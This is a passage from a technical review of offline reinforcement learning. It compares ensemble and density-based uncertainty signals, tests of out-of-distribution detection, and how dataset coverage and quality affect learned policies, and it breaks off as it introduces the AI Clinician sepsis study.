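Training an ensemble can take less time than its number of networks would imply, because a graphics processor can run the members in parallel. This is how EDAC trained faster than CQL. But grid pseudo-counts were nearly four times as fast as PBRL's ten networks. The extra memory and computation are likely to matter more with large models that read images or text, since a full ensemble multiplies both. To reduce them, Ghasemipour and colleagues tried three designs in which the ensemble members share most of their weights. These were competitive on locomotion but failed with most settings on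 AntMaze. UNIQ also saves memory by sharing weights, but Upadhyay tested it only on locomotion.

Tuning is a problem for both kinds of method. SAC-N needs a different number of networks for different tasks, and Neggatu and colleagues point out that there is no clear way to choose that number from the task or the data. The settings for MSG's penalty and CQL-style term varied between mazes, as the count penalties and density weights did between datasets. The methods of Beeson and Montana and of Neggatu and colleagues need less adjustment, and both rely on imitation.

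Ensembles are also sensitive to training choices. An and colleagues report a score of 100.3 for SAC-N on Hopper's medium data, while Upadhyay, drawing on published benchmark results, lists 40.8. A density model also has settings to choose, but a user can check it on held-out records because the log contains examples of what it should recognise. A user can't check an ensemble in the same way because the log contains no correct values for unrecorded actions.

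The strongest argument for using uncertainty is that it leaves more room to improve on the recorded decisions. On HalfCheetah's medium data, imitation scored 43.2, CQL 46.9 and SAC-N 67.5. An ensemble can rate an unrecorded action as reliable if all its members predict similar results, as a linear model correctly did for the two heaters that the family had never run together. DASP, which estimates the density of the *next* state, did about as well as EDAC on this dataset, so it is mainly the methods that keep each action close to the recorded ones that have less room to improve.

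Letting an ensemble depart from the data is dangerous when its networks agree for the wrong reason, as they did on Hopper's expert dataset. When a dataset is narrow and comes from a skilled decision-maker, staying close to it makes sense because most departures are likely to be mistakes. When a dataset contains varied, mediocre decisions, an ensemble has more examples of failure to learn from and more to gain by departing from them.

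## Direct tests of whether the signals find bad estimates

Benchmark scores can't show whether a warning signal identifies bad estimates, so several groups have tested the signals separately. They compute a signal for many state-action pairs and compare it with a known fact about each pair, usually whether the log contains similar pairs and occasionally the size of an actual prediction error.

### Detection, ranking and calibration

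The *detection rate* is the share of unfamiliar pairs that a signal flags at a given threshold. A signal that flags every pair has a detection rate of 100 per cent, so researchers also report false alarms or use the *AUC*, which covers all thresholds. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar pair gets a higher signal than a randomly chosen familiar one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

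These numbers depend on what counts as unfamiliar. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) note in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* that reinforcement learning has no agreed definition of out-of-distribution. Some studies use the term for states that were rare in training, others for an environment that has changed since training. They study programs that learn by trial and error, but the definition matters just as much offline.

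*Rank correlation with error* measures whether pairs with a higher signal also have larger errors. Suppose the errors of five heater settings, listed in order of increasing signal, rank 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th. With d as the difference between a setting's two ranks and n as the number of settings,

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8

A signal is *calibrated* if the errors it predicts are typically about as large as the actual errors. For example, where it predicts a typical error of 2, the actual errors are typically about 2. A signal of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 for errors of 1, 2 and 3 has a perfect rank correlation but is poorly calibrated, because its values are a hundred times too small.

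Of these measures, rank correlation with the error in the *value estimate* is the most relevant to finding unreliable decisions, because that error leads a policy to choose badly. Calibration also matters if a method subtracts the signal from the estimate. In the heating example, untried full power was estimated at 15 instead of 10, and after a penalty of 0.05 it would still have the highest estimate, even if every other action had a smaller penalty. A detection rate only measures whether a signal detects missing data.

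### Detecting unfamiliar actions with a diffusion model

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, build a detector from *diffusion models*, networks that learn to remove noise from data. Their method, DOSER, trains one network on the logged actions in each state and another on the logged states. To score an action a in state s, it

1. adds noise to the action, giving a + σε, where ε is standard normal noise and σ is a noise level drawn at random;
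2. has the network estimate the original action from the noisy one, giving â;
3. computes the reconstruction error E(s, a) = ‖a − â‖;
4. flags the action if E is above a chosen percentile of the errors on the log itself.

The family in the earlier example uses only 1 or 3 kilowatts. If DOSER adds a little noise to 3 kilowatts, the network recovers 3 and the error is close to zero. If it adds the same noise to 5 kilowatts, the network still returns about 3, the nearest setting in its training data, and the error is about 2.

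Wang and colleagues argue that this works better than a variational autoencoder when recorded actions fall into several clusters. Whether it does depends on the noise level σ, because a network that restores an action in one step returns an average of the possible originals. With σ at 0.2, an ideal network's average error is close to zero for the recorded setting of 3 kilowatts and about 0.9 for 2 kilowatts, which the family never used. With σ at 2, the error is about 0.8 for 3 kilowatts and 0.35 for 2 kilowatts, so the unrecorded setting looks more familiar than the recorded one.

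To measure detection, Wang and colleagues took 5,000 logged pairs and made 5,000 unfamiliar ones by adding random noise to the actions. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile.

| Scale of the added noise | Detection rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58% | 0.964 |
| 1.0 | 97% | 0.998 |
| 5.0 | 100% | 1.000 |

The false-alarm rate was 0.9 per cent. The larger disturbances are easy to spot because D4RL's locomotion actions only run from −1 to 1 in each dimension, and noise of scale 5 almost always pushes at least one dimension outside that range. The detector missed two in five of the small disturbances, which are the kind a trained policy is more likely to produce.

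Half the test pairs were unfamiliar, which also makes the alarms look more reliable than they might be in use. At the 0.5 scale, 99 per cent of the flagged pairs were unfamiliar. If only one pair in a hundred were unfamiliar, that figure would fall to about 41 per cent at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

### The navigation test

Wang and colleagues compared DOSER's score with three other signals on a walk along a line from −10 to 10. Each step is between −1 and 1, and the reward is higher the closer the walker is to zero. They made two logs of 500,000 steps by adding noise to the best action, up to 0.05 in the expert log and up to 0.5 in the medium one. The rival signals were

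- the variance in the predictions of five networks that had learned how the walker moves;
- the variance in one value network's predictions over 20 passes, with a tenth of its units switched off at random each time, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout;
- the reconstruction error of a variational autoencoder.

Wang and colleagues report that the diffusion score cleanly separated recorded from unrecorded actions across the whole space. The autoencoder was next best, while the ensemble often scored unrecorded actions as familiar. The paper presents these results as heatmaps, without detection rates or correlations.

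They blame the ensemble's failure on confusion between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. But they describe no randomness in the walker's movement, only in which steps the log contains. A simpler explanation is that the networks had learned the rule

next position = position + step

and applied it correctly to steps that the log didn't contain. In the medium log the recorded steps vary by up to 0.5 either way, which is plenty to learn a straight-line relationship. Five networks that agree on the right answer *should* have low variance. The test counts this as a failure because it labels a pair by whether the log contains it.

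The expert log is less clear. To the right of zero, the walker nearly always steps left by about 1, so a network could fit the data well by subtracting 1 from the position and ignoring the step. If all five networks did that, they would agree on predictions that are wrong for other steps. A similar problem arose in the house where both heaters always ran together, so the log could hardly separate their effects.

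Wang and colleagues could have tested directly whether each signal was high where a network's estimate was wrong, because they had already computed the correct value of every position and step to create the logs. Instead, they used heatmaps to compare the signals with where the data lie.

DOSER itself relies on networks being right about unfamiliar actions, because it uses a learned simulator to predict what each flagged action would do. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained five such simulators and treated an action as harmful if their predictions varied too much. This check filtered out fewer than 5 per cent of actions and brought no noticeable improvement on HalfCheetah. They think this suggests that the simulator generalises reasonably well to moderately unfamiliar actions, although they add that five networks may be too few. In their navigation test, however, they count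 agreement between networks as an error.

### Sparing the promising actions

DOSER divides flagged actions into promising and harmful ones. It predicts the state that follows the flagged action and the state that follows the best of ten familiar actions. The flagged action is promising if its next state is itself familiar and has at least as high a value as the other next state. The training targets are then

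harmful: the lowest possible value, which is −366 on HalfCheetah

promising: 0.9 × [ Q of the best familiar action + difference between the two next-state values ]

If the best familiar heater setting has a value of 10, and the next-state values are 11 for full power and 9.5 for the familiar setting, full power gets a target of 0.9 × (10 + 11 − 9.5) = 10.35. The rule leaves out the immediate reward, so full power can look promising because it leaves the house warmer, even when the energy cost is high.

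On the nine medium, medium-replay and medium-expert locomotion datasets, DOSER averaged 93.2 over four seeds. A2PR, which also steers the policy towards actions it judges to be better, averaged 93.0. EDAC isn't in the comparison, but its published scores on these datasets average about 93. On two pen-twirling datasets, DOSER averaged 83.6 and the best other method averaged 72.7, though DOSER's standard deviations there were 9 and 15 points.

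The ablation varied what DOSER does with a flagged action and kept everything else the same:

| Treatment of flagged actions | Average score on the nine datasets |
|---|---|
| penalise all of them | 91.6 |
| penalise only the harmful ones | 92.1 |
| also raise the value of the promising ones | 93.2 |

Penalising every unfamiliar action lowered the average score by only 1.6 points. The largest drop was on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, from 63.0 to 58.8. Exempting the promising actions from the penalty without raising their value lowered the score on three of the nine datasets. These results suggest that penalising all unfamiliar actions makes a policy miss some good ones, but it can do nearly as well without them on these benchmarks.

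Wang and colleagues also show that promising actions end up with higher value estimates than harmful ones. This can't confirm the classification, because training pushes the estimates for promising actions up and those for harmful actions down. Since the benchmarks are simulators, a stronger check would be to take each flagged action in the simulator, record the reward that follows, and count how many promising ones turn out well.

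DOSER can also count an action as unfamiliar even though it appears in the dataset. For the medium-expert data on HalfCheetah and Hopper, it sets the threshold at the 80th percentile, so a fifth of the recorded actions count as out-of-distribution by design.

### The dispute over random network distillation

*Random network distillation* measures familiarity with two networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to copy its outputs on the logged pairs. The copy should be good near the log and poor elsewhere, so the penalty is

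b(s, a) = ‖ copy(s, a) − original(s, a) ‖²

Researchers first used this quantity to reward programs for exploring new states. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, Rezaeifar and colleagues (2021) tried subtracting it from the reward instead. It didn't separate logged state-action pairs from others well enough, so they switched to the reconstruction error of a variational autoencoder.

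Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, repeated the experiment on Walker2d's medium data and got the opposite result. They compared the penalty on logged actions, random actions, and logged actions with various amounts of noise added. The penalty rose with the amount of noise and separated the groups about as well as disagreement among 25 value networks did. The only difference they found in the earlier code was that the copying network had two fewer layers than the network it was copying, which may have left it unable to copy well even on the log. They couldn't confirm that this was the cause because the published settings were incomplete.

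Yet a policy trained with the penalty still scored worse than CQL. To find out why, Nikulin and colleagues removed the value estimates and trained a policy mainly to make the penalty small. Because logged actions have the lowest penalties, the policy should have learned to imitate them. With the usual design, which feeds the state and action into the random network side by side, the penalty stayed high, and the policy's actions sometimes moved further from the logged ones.

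The remedy was to change how the state enters the random network. In a design called FiLM, the state determines how much to scale and shift the features computed from the action:

new features = scale(s) × features + shift(s)

With this change, the policy successfully imitated the logged actions. In a toy problem with four states and two-dimensional actions, the penalty's gradient pointed towards the logged actions from everywhere, whereas with the usual design it did so only near them. The conditioning therefore explains the poor scores. It does not explain the earlier finding of poor detection, because Nikulin and colleagues got good detection with the usual design.

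A signal used to train a policy needs a useful gradient as well as good detection. A penalty of 0 on every recorded action and 5 on every other action would separate the two perfectly, but it would give a policy that chose unrecorded actions no gradient toward recorded ones. With FiLM, the method averaged 85.2 on 18 locomotion datasets, the same as EDAC, without training a large ensemble.

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, asked a finer question, whether the penalty follows the *number* of records. Their version has several random networks, and each time a pair comes up in training, the copy learns from one of them chosen at random. After n records, the ideal copy is the average of n random draws. Its expected squared output is then μ² + v/n, where μ is the random networks' average output and v is their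 variance, so

(copy² − μ²) / v

is an unbiased estimate of 1/n. On artificial data, the original penalty differed from the 1/√n pattern by 0.095, measured as KL divergence, and the new one differed by 0.048. The estimate is noisiest when n is small, which is when a warning matters most, so Yang and colleagues combine it with a term like the original penalty.

Their method averaged 86.0 on the locomotion tasks over ten seeds, compared with 82.6 for Nikulin and colleagues' version. But a signal can match the count perfectly without matching the error. In the earlier example, such a signal would still mark the 100 noisy records as more reliable than the 4 steady ones.

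### When unfamiliar inputs get a high density

A density model can also fail in the opposite direction, by assigning higher likelihoods to unfamiliar inputs than to the data it learned from. Wang and colleagues give this as a reason to use reconstruction error instead of likelihood. The best-known evidence is in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019), where a model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to the photographs it was trained on.

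This can happen because density measures probability per unit of volume. In many dimensions, the region with the highest density can be so small that data almost never fall in it. Take data from a standard normal distribution in D dimensions. The log-density at a point x is

log p(x) = −(D/2) · log(2π) − ‖x‖²/2

which is highest at the centre, where ‖x‖² = 0. For real samples ‖x‖² averages D, because each dimension contributes 1. The centre's log-density is therefore D/2 higher than a typical sample's, even though hardly any samples lie near the centre when D is large. Inputs that vary less than the training data get the same advantage, and house-number photographs do vary less than photographs of animals and vehicles.

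| Data | Numbers per input | Average log-density advantage of the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper action | 3 | 1.5 |
| Hopper state and action | 14 | 7 |
| Adroit pen-twirling action | 24 | 12 |
| Colour image of 32 × 32 pixels | 3,072 | 1,536 |

These figures assume a normal distribution, which robot data don't follow, but they suggest where the problem would be serious. The effect should be mild for methods such as SPOT that estimate the density of an action in a given state, because each action in the locomotion tasks consists of only three to six numbers. For a hand with 24 joints, a model might rate an action setting every joint to its average position as highly typical, even if no recorded action came close to it. The problem is most serious when estimating the density of states that are images.

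Wang and colleagues cite evidence of this failure in other kinds of data but don't demonstrate it for state-action pairs. One of their results suggests that likelihood and reconstruction error often agree. On HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, DOSER's reconstruction error had a correlation of 0.78 with the negative log-likelihood from a variational autoencoder. If likelihood had ranked most of those pairs backwards, DOSER's error would have too. Likelihood could still fail on unusual pairs, so a fair test would compare the two scores on unfamiliar actions near the centre of the recorded range.

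### Comparing uncertainty with true model error

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) trained ensembles of simulators on D4RL logs from HalfCheetah and Hopper, then compared six uncertainty penalties with the simulators' squared error in predicting the next state.

They did this in two settings. For the transfer test, they ran the simulators on logs from other policies in the same environment. For the exploitation test, they trained policies inside the simulators with no penalty and kept the five whose predicted reward was most inflated. They then replayed those policies' states and actions in the real environment to see what happened. The exploitation test is closer to the danger in offline learning, because training pushes the policy toward the simulators' mistakes.

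The table gives rank correlations with the true error. It leaves out the ensemble variance, which did about as well as the standard deviation.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, transfer | Hopper, transfer | HalfCheetah, exploitation | Hopper, exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard deviation of the ensemble | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| largest gap between two simulators' predictions | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
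| largest variance that any simulator predicts | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| variance of the simulators' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| divergence of one simulator from the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The top three penalties rank errors fairly well, but the other two are nearly useless on HalfCheetah. The fall from about 0.8 to 0.6 on HalfCheetah under exploitation shows that a signal can look good on ordinary data but be less reliable for the actions a policy favours.

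Lu and colleagues then tested how well each penalty detected unusually large prediction errors and unusually large distances from the nearest record during simulated runs. With the worst 10 per cent of cases counted as events, the standard deviation had an AUC of 0.90 for errors and 0.79 for distance. The penalties were better at finding wrong predictions than missing data, and they sometimes indicated high certainty at points far from the logged data. Lu and colleagues suggest that this may be part of why learned simulators help, since the simulators can supply accurate examples from outside the data. In a detection test like the navigation task, high certainty at such points would count against the ensemble.

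None of the six penalties measured distance from the logged data, so the experiment doesn't show whether data density would have ranked the errors better or worse than the ensemble did. D4RL's robots also move deterministically. In a random environment, a penalty based on predicted variance would flag even outcomes that are noisy but well understood.

Lu and colleagues call their correlations a test of calibration, but rank correlation ignores the size of the penalties, which their tuning experiments show matters. The ensemble variance is the square of the standard deviation, so both rank state-action pairs in almost the same order. Yet the variance never led to high scores on Hopper, and it did much better than the standard deviation on HalfCheetah. Squaring makes large penalties larger relative to small ones, which no single multiplier can undo.

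Yu, Kumar and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion about uncertainty estimates in *COMBO*. They tested the largest predicted variance, the penalty in MOPO's published version, on two tasks that require behaviour unlike the log. In one, the running HalfCheetah robot must jump, and in the other, a four-legged robot must walk at an angle. They fitted a straight line to predict the true model error from the penalty, and its predictions were poor. They suggest that this may be the main reason for MOPO's weak results on these tasks. COMBO lowers the values of simulated state-action pairs, as CQL does for unrecorded actions, and does not estimate uncertainty.

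The two studies are compatible. A linear fit is a stricter test than a rank correlation, and Lu and colleagues' linear correlations for this penalty were only 0.41 to 0.55. Yu and colleagues examined one penalty on two difficult tasks. Their results are good evidence against relying on that penalty when a task requires new behaviour, but weaker evidence against ensembles in general, because the standard deviation did better in all four of Lu and colleagues' rank comparisons.

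### From model error to value error

An error in the predicted next state doesn't always cause an error in the value estimate. If a simulator gets the overnight outdoor temperature wrong by three degrees, the heating decision may not change. But if it predicts that the boiler's water will be half a degree below the cut-out temperature when it is actually above, the estimated value of running at full power could be badly wrong. A signal computed from only one step will also miss errors that the Bellman update carries back from later states.

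None of these experiments compares a signal with value errors, although a simulator makes that possible. For each state-action pair in a test set, a researcher could take the action in the simulator and then follow the learned policy. The error is the value estimate minus the discounted reward. Its rank correlations with density and with ensemble disagreement would allow the two kinds of signal to be compared on the same scale. The test set should include actions that the policy prefers to the recorded ones.

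## Experiments that change the dataset and hold the method fixed

Comparisons between methods rarely isolate the effect of sparse data, because the methods also differ in their base algorithms and settings. Researchers can avoid this by training the same algorithm on several logs of the same task. If the algorithm fails only on the logs with poor coverage, its design can't explain the difference. Li and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind by cutting patches of data out of a maze log.

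Most experiments change the whole log, which changes several of its properties at once. For example, if an expert takes over control of a family's heater, the recorded decisions get better but also more alike. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) describes this as the basic trade-off in offline learning. A log needs good actions, but a program can outperform the behaviour policy only if the log also shows what happens after other actions, many of them bad. Experiments therefore have to measure a log's breadth and quality separately.

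### Measuring breadth and quality

Schweighofer, Dinu and colleagues (2021), in *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give each log two scores:

state-action coverage = unique pairs in the log / unique pairs in a reference log of the same size

trajectory quality = (average return in the log − random return) / (expert return − random return)

Schweighofer and colleagues measured a dataset's coverage by dividing its number of distinct state-action pairs by the number in a reference log of the same length. If 1,000 hours of heating records contain 60 distinct pairs and the reference log contains 400, the coverage is 60/400 = 0.15. Their reference log contained everything an online program did while it learned the task, because they assumed this log would be the most varied.

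In CartPole, the reward is 1 for every step the pole stays up. In one of their runs, random episodes averaged 22.2, the best online policy scored 500, and the episodes in the online program's training log averaged 208. The log's quality is therefore (208 − 22.2) / (500 − 22.2) = 0.39.

Coverage counts each state-action pair once, however many records it has, so it measures the dataset's breadth but not its density. This suits tasks in which outcomes hardly vary. Quality can also mislead, because it averages over whole trajectories. One CartPole dataset took a fifth of its steps from an expert, but its quality was only 0.01 because the expert's 20,000 steps made up about 40 long episodes, against some 3,600 short random ones. A method that learns from single steps gets much more expert data from this dataset than one would expect from the score.

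### How nine algorithms responded

Schweighofer and colleagues made 150 datasets from six simple environments. The decisions in each dataset came from a random policy, an expert, an expert that acted at random a fifth of the time, a mix of the random policy and the expert, or an agent learning online. The team trained each of nine algorithms five times on every dataset.

DQN, a standard online algorithm with no protection against extrapolation error, and two of its variants needed high coverage to find a good policy. One variant, REM, trains 200 value estimates and mixes them with random weights, so having many estimates doesn't remove the need for coverage if the method ignores their disagreement. Imitation needed high quality. BCQ, CQL and CRR, which keep the policy near the recorded actions, did well when either coverage or quality was high, or when both were moderate.

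The results fit Buckman and colleagues' finding that an unpenalised method did well on random logs and badly on near-optimal ones. *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) provides a more direct test. DQN performed poorly even on high-reward logs, and enforcing broader coverage improved it substantially in every environment. CQL improved little because its pessimism already let it learn from good trajectories. Coverage and conservatism therefore seem to be partial substitutes.

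Schweighofer and colleagues scored each run by the best policy from any point in training, which they found by testing policies in the environment. This overstates the performance of algorithms that improve and then collapse. Coverage also tended to fall as quality rose across their logs, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two.

*Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2024) later applied both measures to games with very large numbers of players. It reports that performance followed coverage closely, while quality was a weaker predictor except on expert and fully random logs.

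### Learning to schedule from random decisions

In most benchmarks, random logs are the worst to learn from, but van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025) found the opposite in factory scheduling in *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*. Each job is a series of operations that must happen in order, and the policy repeatedly chooses which operation to start on which free machine. The aim is to finish the last operation as early as possible.

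Their algorithm, CDQAC, combines CQL's penalty with a value network that predicts a range of possible returns. They trained it on four logs covering the same 500 problems. One came from simple dispatching rules, such as "take the job with the most work left". Another came from a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of schedules by recombining them. The third combined the first two, and the fourth came from random choices. The gap in the table is the percentage by which the learned policy's finishing time exceeded the best known one, so lower is better.

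| Log | Schedules per problem | Coverage | Quality | Distance to nearest records | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dispatching rules | 16 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.033 | 12.3% |
| genetic algorithm | 200 | 2.96 | 0.89 | 0.030 | 13.1% |
| both | 216 | 3.96 | 0.81 | 0.029 | 11.3% |
| random | 100 | 7.70 | 0.58 | 0.031 | 10.7% |

The random log gave the best policy, even though the best random schedules had an average gap of 28.2 per cent. The genetic algorithm's log had the highest quality but gave the worst policy. This ranking did not hold for every method. Imitation did best on the genetic algorithm's log, and IQL, which never evaluates unrecorded actions, did worst on the random log.

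The distance column measures *local support density*. For each of 100 problems, van Remmerden and colleagues ran CDQAC's policy 1,000 times and kept the best schedule. They used a trained network to turn every step into a list of numbers, then averaged the distance from each step of that schedule to the ten most similar steps in the log. A short distance means the log has plenty of data near good decisions. The combined log was the densest by this measure but had only about half as many unique pairs as the random log.

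They added four logs that mixed rule-following with random actions, and calculated rank correlations with the gap across all eight:

| Measure | Correlation with the gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| coverage | −0.946 | 0.0006 |
| quality | 0.157 | 0.711 |
| distance to nearest records | 0.578 | 0.14 |

The negative sign means that broader logs gave smaller gaps, as expected. Larger distances went with larger gaps, also as expected, but that correlation isn't statistically significant.

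This is weaker evidence against local density than it looks. Coverage varied almost eightfold among the original four logs, while the distances differed by at most 14 per cent. The case for breadth over local density also depends largely on the random log, the only one of the eight on which the two measures clearly disagree. Without it, the same calculation on the published average gaps gives about −0.96 for coverage and 0.95 for distance.

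The logs also differ in size, which complicates the comparison. Schweighofer and colleagues' definition requires a reference log of equal size, but the reference here, the dispatching-rule log, has 16 schedules per problem and the random log has 100. Size can't explain why the random log gave better results than the genetic algorithm's log, which was twice as large and much more repetitive.

The four added logs help rule out the possibility that CDQAC simply suits random data. The best result, a gap of 10.45 per cent, came from a log that combined the genetic algorithm's schedules with some that followed dispatching rules 80 per cent of the time. That log also had the highest coverage of the eight, at 8.38.

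### Why breadth may suit scheduling

van Remmerden and colleagues give two reasons why random data work so well here. The first is the reward, which is minus the delay that each choice adds to the finishing time. If the schedule so far ends at hour 10, an operation that ends at hour 12 earns −2, and one that fits into an idle period earns 0. The rewards add up to exactly what the policy is trying to improve, so even a terrible schedule contains accurate information about each choice. A value-based method can then join the good start of one schedule to the good end of another.

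The other reason is that every schedule has the same number of steps. A random scheduler makes poor choices but still places every operation, so its log contains decisions from the beginning, middle and end. By contrast, a robot that moves at random falls over almost at once, so its log contains nothing about running. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* points out that a random policy covers the available actions well, but only in the states it can reach.

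They tested these explanations by removing each property in turn, using small problems with ten jobs and five machines. The table shows the gaps in per cent.

| Log | Standard | Schedules cut short | Every delay scored −1 | Reward only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dispatching rules | 11.9 | 27.4 | 19.8 | 13.7 |
| genetic algorithm | 11.9 | 38.0 | 17.6 | 12.9 |
| both | 11.9 | 33.8 | 17.7 | 12.9 |
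| random | 11.6 | 39.1 | 20.5 | 13.7 |

The random log went from best to worst in all three cases, though it only tied with the dispatching rules when the reward came at the end. This supports the explanation, but the random log had hardly been ahead on these small problems. Cutting schedules short was also a drastic change. With a 10 per cent chance of stopping at each step and about 50 operations, only about one schedule in 200 would reach the end, so all four logs lost most of their data on late decisions.

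Many control tasks lack one or both of these properties. A walking robot's episode ends when it falls, and an AntMaze robot gets no reward until it reaches the goal. The scheduling result is a good reason to collect varied data when every attempt runs to completion and each step has an informative reward, but it doesn't show that random data would be enough to teach a robot to walk.

### Coverage that varies from state to state

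A dataset can be broad overall but narrow in particular states. For example, nearly all drivers stop at a red light, but they merge onto a motorway in many different ways, some of them dangerous. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets*, call such datasets *heteroskedastic*, a statistical term for data whose spread varies. They argue that a single constraint on the whole policy can't suit both kinds of state.

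One example is a maze of narrow corridors and wide rooms, with a log that covers all the states evenly. In the corridors, the logged actions always lead towards the goal, but in the rooms they lead away from the goal 80 per cent of the time. A good policy has to copy the logged actions in the corridors and depart from them in the rooms.

Suppose the policy is penalized α for each unit of probability it moves away from the logged actions. In a corridor, the estimated value of an unrecorded turn into the wall is 5 higher than that of the recorded move, so α must be above 5 to prevent the turn. In a room, the rare action that leads to the exit really is worth 2 more than the others, so the policy will switch to it only if α is below 2. No value of α works in both places. In the experiment, CQL and a weighted form of imitation failed at every constraint strength Singh and colleagues tried. Strongly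 constrained policies got stuck in the rooms, and weakly constrained ones hit the corridor walls.

They measure the problem with *differential concentrability*:

C_diff = average over pairs of states of ( √(D(s₁)/μ(s₁)) − √(D(s₂)/μ(s₂)) )²

C_diff compares two states drawn at random from those the new policy visits. It uses D(s), which is how far the new policy's action probabilities are from the log's in state s, and μ(s), which is the state's share of the log. With two equally common states, C_diff is 2 if D is 0 in one and 2 in the other. If D is 2 in both, C_diff is 0, although the policy has moved further from the log overall. Singh and colleagues prove that when C_diff is large, a single constraint may allow little safe improvement, even at its best strength.

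Their remedy, ReDS, changes CQL's penalty term to

½ · average Q under the policy + ½ · average Q under ρ − average Q in the log

Training minimises this quantity. The last term raises the estimates of all recorded actions, which in ordinary CQL includes common bad actions. The distribution ρ cancels much of that effect. It is fitted to the recorded actions, with each action weighted by exp(−A/τ), where A is how much better the action is than the policy's average and τ controls how much the weights differ. With τ = 1, an action that is 2 worse than average gets a weight of 7.4, and one that is 2 better gets 0.14. The policy can then choose rare but good actions in the rooms, but it still has to stay close to the recorded actions in the corridors. It succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts at the maze.

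Singh and colleagues also made new AntMaze logs. As a practical measure of unevenness, they used the standard deviation of D across states, which was 2 for D4RL's own AntMaze logs. On new logs with a standard deviation of 18, ReDS scored 73 in the medium maze and 53 in the large one, against 55 and 42 for CQL. ReDS showed no clear gain on logs with a standard deviation of 9, where it scored 74 and 45 against 73 and 50 for CQL. The pattern was the same for robot tasks learned from camera images. ReDS raised the success rate from 6.1 to 23.1 per cent on a sorting task with very uneven data, but only from 31.2 to 31.4 per cent on an easier version with more even data.

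The AntMaze results come from three seeds, and Singh and colleagues used trials in the simulator to choose when to stop training. ReDS also beat CQL by an average of 4.5 points on six ordinary locomotion datasets, which they consider much more even, so unevenness may not explain all of its advantage.

### Logs from deliberate exploration

A log can also be designed to have broad coverage. *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2022) collected the ExORL data by letting programs control simulated robots and explore without any reward. Some programs tried to reach states that were hard to predict, and others tried to spread their visits widely. The researchers then calculated the reward each recorded step would have earned on a chosen task, and trained five algorithms on the data with these rewards added.

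On broad logs, TD3, an online algorithm with no safeguards for offline learning, usually beat CQL, CRR and TD3+BC, which adds an imitation term to TD3. TD3+BC did best on logs from an agent that was learning the task. A constraint that protects a policy when the log is narrow can therefore worsen its performance when the log is broad.

Exploration also made the data useful for more than one task. Data logged while a robot learned to stand did little to teach it to walk, run or flip. Replacing that data with exploratory data raised TD3's average score on the four tasks by 106 per cent. When Yarats and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data and kept the total at a million steps, a mix with 25 per cent exploratory data was nearly as good for learning a new task as exploratory data alone.

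Broader exploration didn't always help. With a simulated arm that had to reach a target, random movements gave better data than any of the exploration programs, which drove the arm outside its workspace, where there was little reward. On the running HalfCheetah robot, policies learned from exploratory data fell well short of the best policy, probably because the programs seldom made the robot run fast. The approach also requires free exploration, which hospitals, for example, can't allow.

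### From a whole log to a single decision

Coverage and quality scores can help with choosing a method. A narrow log of good decisions favours imitation or a strong constraint, while a broad log allows more freedom to depart from the logged decisions. But the scores have no universal scale, so a threshold from one study can't be carried over to another. In Schweighofer and colleagues' study, a coverage of 1 means the log has as many unique state-action pairs as an online program's training log. In the scheduling study, it means the log has the same number of unique pairs as a set of 16 dispatching-rule schedules per problem.

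High coverage can also improve a policy without making its value estimates more accurate. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) argues that the main difficulty is often getting a policy to act well in the states it meets when deployed, and that broad datasets help because they contain more of those states. It recommends prioritizing coverage over quality when collecting data, particularly around the states the best policy is likely to visit. A single score for the whole dataset doesn't show which states are well covered.

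For example, suppose two heating logs each contain 300 of 400 possible state-action pairs, and a new policy would use 40 of those 400. The first log contains all 40, but the second lacks one, full power at eight in the morning. The method overestimates the value of that missing pair, and the error spreads to the decisions at seven and six. The two logs have the same overall coverage, but only the second produces an error that favors heating the house.

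A coverage score for a whole log cannot rank the decisions within it, even if it perfectly ranks logs by the quality of the policies they produce. Ranking decisions requires a measure that varies within the log. Van Remmerden and colleagues calculated such a measure, the distance to the nearest records at each step of a good schedule, but they averaged the distances before comparing them with performance. Like the direct tests of warning signals, their study therefore lacks a comparison with the errors in individual value estimates.

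## Evidence from records of real decisions

Researchers can test a policy for a simulated robot by running it, but with hospital records they have to judge a new policy from what doctors did. Each patient received one course of treatment, and nobody knows how the alternatives would have turned out. Sparse data therefore make both the policy and its evaluation less reliable.

### The AI Clinician

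The best-known case is the AI Clinician, a program that recommends treatment for sepsis, in which an infection leads to organ failure. Doctors treating sepsis repeatedly decide how much intravenous fluid to give and how much vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, built the program from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions from a separate database of 128 US hospitals. They trained it as follows:

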